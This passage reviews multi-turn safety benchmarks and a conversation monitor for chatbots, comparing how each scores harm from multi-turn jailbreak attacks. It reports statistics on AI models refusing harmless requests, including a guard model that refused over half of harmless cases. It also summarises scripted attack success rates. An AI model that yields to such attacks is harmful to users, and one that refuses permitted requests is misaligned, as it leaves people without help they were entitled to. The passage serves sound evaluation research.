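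Guo and colleagues also trained a monitor, TrajSafe, that reads the conversation and can instruct the chatbot to ask about the user's intent, restrict its answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. With Llama-3.1-8B, the monitor lowered the harm score from 86.36% to 9.85%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.90% to 11.64%, an increase of four conversations out of 146. The guard model that reduced harm most lowered the score to 29.55% but led to refusals in 55.48% of harmless cases. With Qwen3-4B and the monitor, only one of the 132 malicious scenarios led to harm, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%. On scenarios from another collection, with plans written by a different model, the monitor lowered Llama's score from 73.08% to 15.38%, which suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on the original scenarios.

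*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to scoring harm over time. Its 4,053 conversations have 3 to 10 turns, and an automatic judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. For one kind of attack, safety fell clearly after turn 4. But the lowest score becomes the conversation's score, so a conversation with one bad reply can score the same as one with ten. The tested model also continues a recorded conversation, so it didn't write the earlier replies. Five experts checked 100 conversations and agreed with the judge more than 80% of the time. In a sample of 100, an agreement of exactly 80% would be compatible with a true rate from 71% to 87%.

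MultiBreak is larger, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, but it gives each conversation a single yes-or-no verdict. MultiBreak kept scripts that automatic judges had rated successful against several models. This selection makes the test demanding, but the success rates don't estimate how often ordinary conversations cause harm.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers more ordinary use and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its multi-turn part has 229 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Each conversation starts without a violation and has its first one at a later turn. The multi-turn part makes 728 checks on the replies and reports the share of conversations with at least one violation.

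| Test | Do users adapt to the replies? | Result for each conversation | Total harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Whether the model produced a harmful completion | No |
| Cao and colleagues | No, recorded history | Lowest safety score of any turn | No |
| Song and colleagues | No, scripted messages | Whether the attack succeeded | No |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | No, messages from real chats | Whether any check found a violation | No |

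Even Li and colleagues, who define risk as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation, report attack success rates as their main results. A reader can ask the same questions about the multi-turn results in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. A success rate alone does not show how much harm occurred in the conversations where the attack succeeded, or whether the others stayed within a limit on total harm.
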